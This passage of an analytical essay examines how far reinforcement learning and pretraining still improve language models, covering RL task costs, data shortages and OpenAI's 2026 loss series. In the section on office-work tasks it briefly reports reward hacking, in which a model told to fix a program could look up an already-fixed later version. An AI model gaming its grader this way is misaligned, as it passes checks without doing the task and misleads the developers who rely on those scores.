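| Cai and colleagues, RL with worked examples | Up | Up 9.8 points (256 attempts) |

In the study in the last row, Cai and colleagues first found problems at the edge of each model's ability. In each of three rounds, they trained the model on a stronger model's solutions to about 20 of these problems, then applied ordinary RL. This small amount of outside help let RL reach problems that had been out of range, so the limit isn't fixed. But someone still has to supply the help, so the leading company faces the same problem as it does with distillation.

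Cheng and colleagues also found that 12.7% of the RL model's answers used an approach that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 base answers compared every pair of items, while 11 of the 16 RL answers used a faster search. But 16 answers is a small sample, and the base model might have used the faster search in a thousand answers.

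The difference between sharpening an old ability and creating a new one also matters less for long tasks. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that RL builds new abilities by improving simple skills that the model then combines. For example, a model that gets each step right half the time completes a 50-step task about once in 10^15 attempts. If RL raises its success on each step to 99%, it completes the task 61% of the time. The ability to complete the task is new in practice, even though the base model could already do each step some of the time.

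Meta reports in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that more RL improved its model's results with both one attempt and 16 attempts per problem, and takes this as a sign that the model's range of solutions didn't shrink. Sixteen attempts may be too few to tell, because in Yue and colleagues' tests the base model usually needed more than 16 to overtake the RL-trained one.

Most of these experiments used models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and far less RL than leading companies use. Yue and colleagues suggested that larger-scale RL and longer interaction with an environment might overcome the limit. OpenAI's unreleased model has since solved or made progress on hundreds of research problems, mostly with a single prompt for each. OpenAI hasn't shown how much RL contributed, but if RL only sharpened the model, its base model must already have been able to produce those solutions occasionally,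 and such a high limit would hardly slow progress in mathematics.

### Gains outside verifiable tasks

Ord worries mainly that RL makes models much better at particular tasks without improving them broadly. Pretraining covers everything people write about, so larger models got better at thousands of things that nobody had planned. RL, by contrast, improves the skills developers choose to train. Ord recalls that DeepMind built a program that beat the best human Go players but could not play even tic-tac-toe. In DeepMind's work on Atari games, training on one game usually interfered with learning another.

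Whether gains from reinforcement learning in one field transfer to another is unpredictable. Cheng and colleagues trained two models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved and the other got worse. Meta's report of steady gains on tasks its model hadn't seen in training is encouraging, but the announcement gives little detail about how different those tasks were from the training tasks.

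The results from 2026 partly support Ord. In the autumn, AI settled famous problems in mathematics, while nearly every model scored zero in law and finance on GDPx. But scores on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the work, rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. Either RL transfers better than Ord expected, or developers have learned to train on a much wider range of work.

Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI and found fast growth in training on office work, such as filing expense reports and updating customer records. A program can check whether a spreadsheet matches a reference copy, and a model can grade a report against a list of criteria. These checks are easier to fool than a proof checker, and interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a task. In one example, a model that had to fix a program could look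 up a later version that someone had already fixed.

An automatic check can miss important problems even when no one cheats. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) reports that the maintainers of software projects would reject almost half of the AI-written changes that an automatic grader accepts on one well-known benchmark. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target.

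### A one-time boost?

Progress may also have sped up only because companies started from almost no RL. If RL takes 1% of a company's training compute, raising its share to half allows 50 times as much RL, but the company can do this only once. After that, RL can grow no faster than the total training budget, which has grown about fivefold a year for frontier models.

The returns may be poor as well. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, compared the two charts that OpenAI published with o1. A hundred times as much thinking when answering raised accuracy on the AIME from about 20% to 80%, while a hundred times as much RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, a company would need 10,000 times as much RL to match the gain from 100 times as much thinking, and a fiftyfold increase in RL would help only as much as a sevenfold increase in thinking.

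Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that these slopes come from a few points on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. Better RL methods can more than double the slope, and OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of spending. Longer thinking also gets cheaper. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of ability falls roughly five- to tenfold a year.

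For a fixed set of tasks, RL does level off. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the success rate R to an S-shaped curve in compute C:

$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. If B is 1, the model makes 91% of the possible gain with ten times C_mid and 99% with a hundred times. The early part of a run predicted the rest well, so a company can estimate the ceiling before reaching it. If the company has harder tasks, it can then switch to them and start a new curve.

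By early December 2026, there was no measured sign that the boost from reinforcement learning (RL) had ended. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index were still rising by about 14 points a year, and METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled. This is evidence against an early slowdown, but better pretraining and AI-assisted research may be making up for weaker returns from RL.

### What the tasks cost

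Each new RL task needs a prompt and a grader. Most also need an environment, which is the software the model acts on, such as a copy of a shopping website or a folder of code with a bug in it. More than 35 companies had started selling environments when SemiAnalysis counted them, and OpenAI had bought copies of hundreds of websites. Barber and Denain collected most of the prices below.

| Item | Reported cost |
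|---|---|
| One task | $200–$2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Compute to train on one task | About $2,400 |
| Copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
| Close copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| Anthropic's possible spending on environments in the year from September 2025 | Over $1 billion |
| OpenAI's projected spending on research compute in 2026 | About $19 billion |

The compute figure comes from Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, which assumes that each task is used five times. Each use involves 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens at $15 per million tokens, or $480. Mechanize sells expensive tasks, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the reasoning is sound. If training on a task costs more than making it, a bad task wastes more money on compute than it cost to make.

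A billion dollars would buy 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each. That is only about 2.4 times as many problems as R1-Zero trained on, though a model learns more from a task that involves a working copy of Slack than from an algebra problem. Human text from the web costs very little by comparison, but it is running out. RL therefore replaces it with a more expensive resource that developers can keep making.

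Transformer puts AI companies' spending on outside data at billions of dollars a year and cites guesses that they use about 20% of their compute to generate data themselves. For OpenAI, 20% would be nearly $4 billion. Companies could afford to spend more, but money may not be the main limit. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds environments for leading developers, told Transformer that the main limit is expertise. One of its projects trains models to resist hidden malicious instructions, and few people in the world are very good at writing such attacks. He warned that developers who try to go too fast will "just produce slop."

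One founder told Barber and Denain that experts aren't that hard to find, but that managing them and checking their work is hard. The difficulty of finding experts may depend on the field, since there are many more accountants than top specialists in attacking AI systems. Whether the main difficulty is finding experts or managing them, the need for skilled people limits how fast the supply of good tasks can grow.

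### Can AI learn jobs that nobody has recorded?

Tom Davidson thinks AI will eventually need far fewer of these tasks. In Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), he accepts that RL has generalized poorly so far and that a data shortage could delay the automation of AI research. But once AI can do that research, he expects it to invent learning algorithms at least as sample-efficient as people, who learn to drive with only about 20 hours of practice.

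His argument depends on the difference between a trained network and the algorithm that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but the algorithm behind AlphaZero can train a network for either game. Researchers designed the Transformer for text, and it also works for images, sound and robots. An algorithm that AI develops on digital tasks should therefore work on physical ones too. It would still need examples, but if 1,000 people in each job recorded their work for four months, AI would have more than 300 years of experience in each job to learn from.

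AlphaZero's algorithm was general but not efficient. It learned each game by playing far more of it than any person could, which is possible only with a perfect simulator. The evidence that an algorithm can be both general and efficient comes from human learning.

Reed replies that efficiency doesn't help when there is no data. The internet holds a great deal of finished code, which is the work itself, but for most jobs it holds only descriptions and advice. Training on those is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. Nobody has a record of the steps in thousands of successful negotiations. AI can't simulate them reliably either, because a simulator would need an accurate model of how real people and markets respond, which can often be learned only by trying.

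In his interview with Transformer, Reed also pointed to tacit skill, which people have but can't fully explain, and to studies that nobody has run. Even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, he expects collecting enough data to take months and the first attempt to train on it to fail. Such delays could add several years. The point about studies is particularly hard to answer, because no learning algorithm can learn the result of a two-year drug trial before it ends.

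Davidson thinks tacit skill is less of a problem. Apprentices pick it up by watching and trying, without a written record, and an AI that learned as efficiently could do the same if employers let it. Davidson expects competition to make employers agree, and guesses that AI could then automate most work in competitive industries within a year. Reed also thinks AI will learn these jobs by doing them, much as Silver and Sutton propose, but he expects it to be slow and expensive.

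Davidson argues that once AI is better than the experts, people will no longer be able to write examples good enough to teach it, and no textbooks will exist for the techniques it invents. He expects this to slow every step by about the same proportion, in which case progress would still accelerate. For example, if successive improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months, and each now takes 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months. But if good data gets harder to make at every step, and the original times are instead multiplied by 1.5, 3 and 6, each improvement takes 18 months and progress no longer accelerates.

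Davidson suggests a way to develop such algorithms that would also test his view. Researchers could develop a learning method on mathematics and code, then see how quickly it learns something very different, such as World of Warcraft, specialist accounting software or an old government computer system. If it needed about as much practice as a person, he would be right that efficient learning carries over between digital tasks. Reed's objection would then apply mainly to work where practice is slow, such as running clinical trials or managing a company for ten years.

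## Did pretraining stop improving, and what changed in 2026?

Pretraining never stopped improving, but at OpenAI it nearly did between 2023 and 2025. In 2026 the company's pretraining loss began to fall about seven times as fast as before. This is strong evidence against the claim that pretraining had already reached its limit in 2024, though it doesn't refute the forecast that training data would run short around 2028.

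A shortage of text would eventually make the loss level off, however much compute a developer added. The loss also stays flat if a developer stops building bigger models, so a flat loss doesn't prove that text has run out.

### The slowdown of 2024

In December 2024, Understanding AI described recent reports from Bloomberg and The Information that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were disappointed with their latest large training runs. Google's next Gemini model was falling short of internal expectations. Anthropic had promised to release Claude 3.5 Opus, the largest model in its family, by the end of the year, then removed the promise from its website. OpenAI's Orion, the intended successor to GPT-4, improved on earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

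The idea soon reached policy research. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were writing AI laws that assumed larger pretraining runs would bring the next advances, while growing evidence suggested this approach "may be hitting a wall".

SemiAnalysis disagreed. It claimed that Claude 3.5 Opus had trained well and that Anthropic had kept it in-house to write synthetic data and help train the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus model and $15 for Sonnet, so it had little commercial reason to sell a large model if it could transfer most of that model's ability to a medium-sized one. SemiAnalysis hinted that OpenAI was using Orion in the same way, but OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

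Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing. Josh You of Epoch AI, quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, believes OpenAI thought the model was worse at coding than the smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. GPT-5, released that summer, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, although each earlier generation of GPT had been about 100 times larger than the last. Continuing that pattern would have taken 10^27 FLOP. Josh You estimates that such a run would have needed at least 200,000 advanced chips, and probably more, when OpenAI had about 500,000 and needed many to serve users and run experiments.

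Transformer concludes that companies had only paused the growth of pretraining, because chips were scarce and researchers had found more efficient ways to turn compute into ability. Neither reason involves a shortage of text.

### OpenAI's loss series

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Code is more predictable than ordinary prose, so these losses are much lower than the ones Gopher and Chinchilla reached on web text and aren't comparable with them. The last column of the table gives the typical probability (the geometric mean) that each model assigned to the correct token.

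| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | 2.68 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.913 | 2.49 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Unreleased internal model | 0.732 | 2.08 | 48% |

The series partly supports the reports of late 2024. GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4 by only half as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.5, and the improvement took nearly two years. But the improvement from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 was more than one and a half times as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) treats the figures as rare evidence from a closed company that pretraining still works.

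Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, measured the change for METR by fitting two connected straight lines. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. They left the internal model out of the fit. Techkoll, a Swedish news site, reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that other ways of fitting the trend give a ratio of between 4 and 10.

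The ratio depends on the fit partly because the loss fell unevenly before 2026. GPT-4 came out at most 15 months after GPT-3.5, so the loss was falling by at least 0.06 a year at that time. It then barely moved, and Zvi Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little despite being released almost three years apart. GPT-4.5 was the exception, and GPT-5.5, a 2026 model, scored about the same. So almost a fifth of the fall in 2026 only brought OpenAI back to a level it had already reached in February 2025.

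OpenAI links particular losses to new abilities. At about 0.91, models could make good use of chain-of-thought reasoning, and below 0.8 they became transformative in cybersecurity and mathematics. OpenAI expects more such abilities at 0.68 to 0.70. At METR's fitted rate, it would reach that range within about four months of the internal model. But OpenAI acknowledges that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, and that it doesn't know what will come next.

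### Equal loss, different ability

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author on the 2020 scaling-law paper, replied on December 4 by publishing Claude's loss curve. He also compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures below come from *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
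|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher, which is about 19 months of progress at the industry's recent pace. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly the same loss, but their scores rise from 130 to 133 to 140.

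These figures give a rough estimate of how much of o3's gain over GPT-4o came after pretraining. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score is 10 points higher. At that rate, the 0.002 difference in loss between GPT-4o and o3 would account for less than one point, so more than 95% of o3's gain came after pretraining. Kaplan credits large-scale reinforcement learning, although other fine-tuning and longer thinking before answering also contributed.

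The pattern continued through 2025. In Epoch AI's own version of the index, OpenAI's best score rose from 147 for o3 in April to 155 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December, while the loss stayed close to GPT-4's. Better pretraining therefore contributed very little to the faster progress that began in late 2024, at least at OpenAI.

GPT-4.5 wasn't a reasoning model, so the table compares a stronger base model that had little RL with a weaker one that had a lot. This comparison doesn't show that pretraining hardly matters. A fairer test would give GPT-4.5 the same RL as o3, but OpenAI hasn't published such a result. If better pretraining raises the chance of solving a problem from one in a million to one in a hundred, RL has successes to reinforce, and the two together achieve much more than either could alone.

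### Is the fall real?

Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts it is possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it had little held-out data.

A small test set makes each measured loss less precise. But every model is tested on the same code, so an unusually hard or easy sample would raise or lower all the losses together and couldn't easily produce a steady fall across several models in a row.

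The change of tokenizer is a more specific problem. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used an older tokenizer than GPT-4o, and the published losses may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 4% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would be equivalent to about 0.868 with the old one, and the true improvement over GPT-4 would be 0.045 instead of 0.009. Such an error would make 2023 and 2024 look too flat, but it couldn't explain a fall in 2026, long after the switch.

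The choice of test material matters more, because a model that trains on more code, or on more recent code, should get better at predicting a software company's files even if it improves less at everything else. Recent models may also know programming tools that didn't exist when OpenAI trained GPT-3.5. OpenAI warns that code is a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3 because of their training data. The series would be more convincing if OpenAI had published the same figures for general text.

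There are two good reasons to think much of the fall is real. First, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's test set, with the same tokenizer, and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI's test code had leaked into the training data for OpenAI's models, we wouldn't necessarily expect another company's model to do so well. Second, according to Techkoll, METR finds that Anthropic's loss, measured on different data, also seems to have fallen faster in 2026. The change is less clear than in OpenAI's loss, partly because Anthropic's loss was already falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat.

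Microsoft suggests that companies report bits per byte. This measure divides the total loss by the length of the original text instead of the number of tokens, so the choice of tokenizer no longer matters. A loss of 0.761 on code that averages 4 bytes per token comes to about 0.27 bits per byte. Companies would still need to agree on a shared test set.

### Explanations for the fall

OpenAI attributes the faster progress in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. It says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

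The public record supports this account. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong post, gw (2026) notes that Greg Brockman described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. Meanwhile it had gained many more chips, so once it solved the problem, it could apply the saved-up research and the unused compute together. gw estimates that GPT-6.2, or an internal model built on the same pretraining, came five or six months after Spud. That was long enough for a very large run, which usually takes three or four months. gw calls this the explanation to beat and criticizes METR for leaving it out.

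A rough calculation also suggests that the fall needs no unusual cause. Under the Chinchilla formula, with the best split between parameters and text, the part of the loss above the floor is proportional to C^(−0.18), where C is compute, so ten times the compute removes about a third of it. The table shows how much extra compute the fall from GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 would represent, counting better algorithms as extra compute. OpenAI doesn't know the floor for its test set, so the table covers several possible values.

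| Assumed floor | Share of the loss above the floor that disappeared | Equivalent increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 2 times |
| 0.5 | 31% | 8 times |
| 0.6 | 42% | 21 times |
| 0.7 | 65% | 380 times |

At the usual rates, compute grows fivefold a year and better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.8. Together they increase effective compute 14-fold a year, or nearly a hundredfold over the roughly 20 months between the two models. Unless the floor is above about 0.66, ordinary growth is enough to explain the whole fall in loss. These figures are only a rough guide, because the exponent comes from experiments on web text with much smaller models. Still, the period that most needs explaining seems to be 2023 to 2025, when OpenAI's resources grew quickly but its models' loss hardly changed.

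AI-assisted research probably doesn't explain how the fall began. The models released around the break in February 2026 depended on research from 2024 and 2025, when agents were much weaker. Even in October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded at only 35% of tasks that involved launching training runs. AI may well have helped with the latest models, as OpenAI says, and its contribution could grow. But a loss curve doesn't show how much of the improvement came from AI and how much from the researchers using it.

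The effect of better data is harder to judge. OpenAI's account doesn't mention it, although "long-term research" could include work on filtering, rephrasing or synthetic text. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's conclusion that a large amount of new data might have started the speed-up in the ability of Anthropic's models but couldn't explain why it lasted. That finding is about ability rather than loss, and about a different company from OpenAI.

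### Why didn't ability speed up as much?

If better pretraining makes models more capable, a sharp break in the loss should show up in tests of ability. METR finds no matching break in the Epoch Capabilities Index or the METR Capability Index. In a December 5 research note, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest an explanation, which Techkoll summarizes.

They think models differ in how well they predict each token and in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer. The loss measures only the first, but both affect scores on the two indices, which let models use output tokens flexibly. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that better use of tokens added 13 points a year to an index until 2026 and better pretraining added 1. If those contributions then changed to 6 and 8, the index would keep rising by 14 points a year with no visible break.

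The explanation fits what we know about OpenAI, which made most of its progress through reasoning models while its loss was flat. It also implies that gains from better use of tokens slowed in 2026, as we might expect if the rapid expansion of RL was partly a one-time boost. Researchers could test this by giving old and new models the same tight limit on output tokens. Scores should then show a clearer break in 2026. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis and reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

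The size of the fall is a problem for any simple version of this explanation. If a fall of 0.028 adds 10 points to the index, as the comparison between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 suggests, the fall of about 0.12 between February and November 2026 should have added roughly 40 points by itself. At its usual pace, the index would have risen by about 10. The two estimates are consistent only if models got much worse at using tokens, which is hard to believe.

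The exchange rate must therefore be wrong for 2026. Some of GPT-4.5's 10 points may come from better fine-tuning, in which case lower loss adds fewer points than the comparison implies. Or OpenAI's models may have improved more at predicting OpenAI's own code than at predicting text in general. General-text losses for the same 13 models would help distinguish these possibilities.

A company's loss curve is a poor guide to how quickly its finished models are improving. At OpenAI, the loss fell much faster in 2026, while ability stayed close to its earlier trend. METR estimates that the ability of Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast as before, but the change in their loss was less clear.

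### What data did they use?

According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP, and many with far less. This gives a rough idea of how much text they needed. Under the Chinchilla rule, a run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens. If Anthropic used ten times as many tokens per parameter, as Meta did with its larger Llama 3 model, the same run would need about 58 trillion. Neither figure would exhaust the supply of distinct usable tokens, for which the central estimate is about 100 trillion.

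A few models could still be much larger, and OpenAI has given no compute figure for GPT-6.2. But even a run of 10^27 FLOP at the ordinary ratio would need about 58 trillion tokens. The leading developers could probably still have trained on mostly fresh text in 2026, if they had collected enough of what exists and were allowed to use it.

Outsiders can't tell how much the 2026 models relied on new human writing. OpenAI's post and Kaplan's published figures don't show how many tokens the recent models trained on, how many times they trained on the same text, or how much of it came from people, other models, code or private sources. If the models relied mainly on new human writing, the shortage of it is still ahead, and their success is little evidence of how developers will cope. If they relied heavily on repeated or synthetic text, developers may already have found a way to keep improving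 pretraining without much new human writing.
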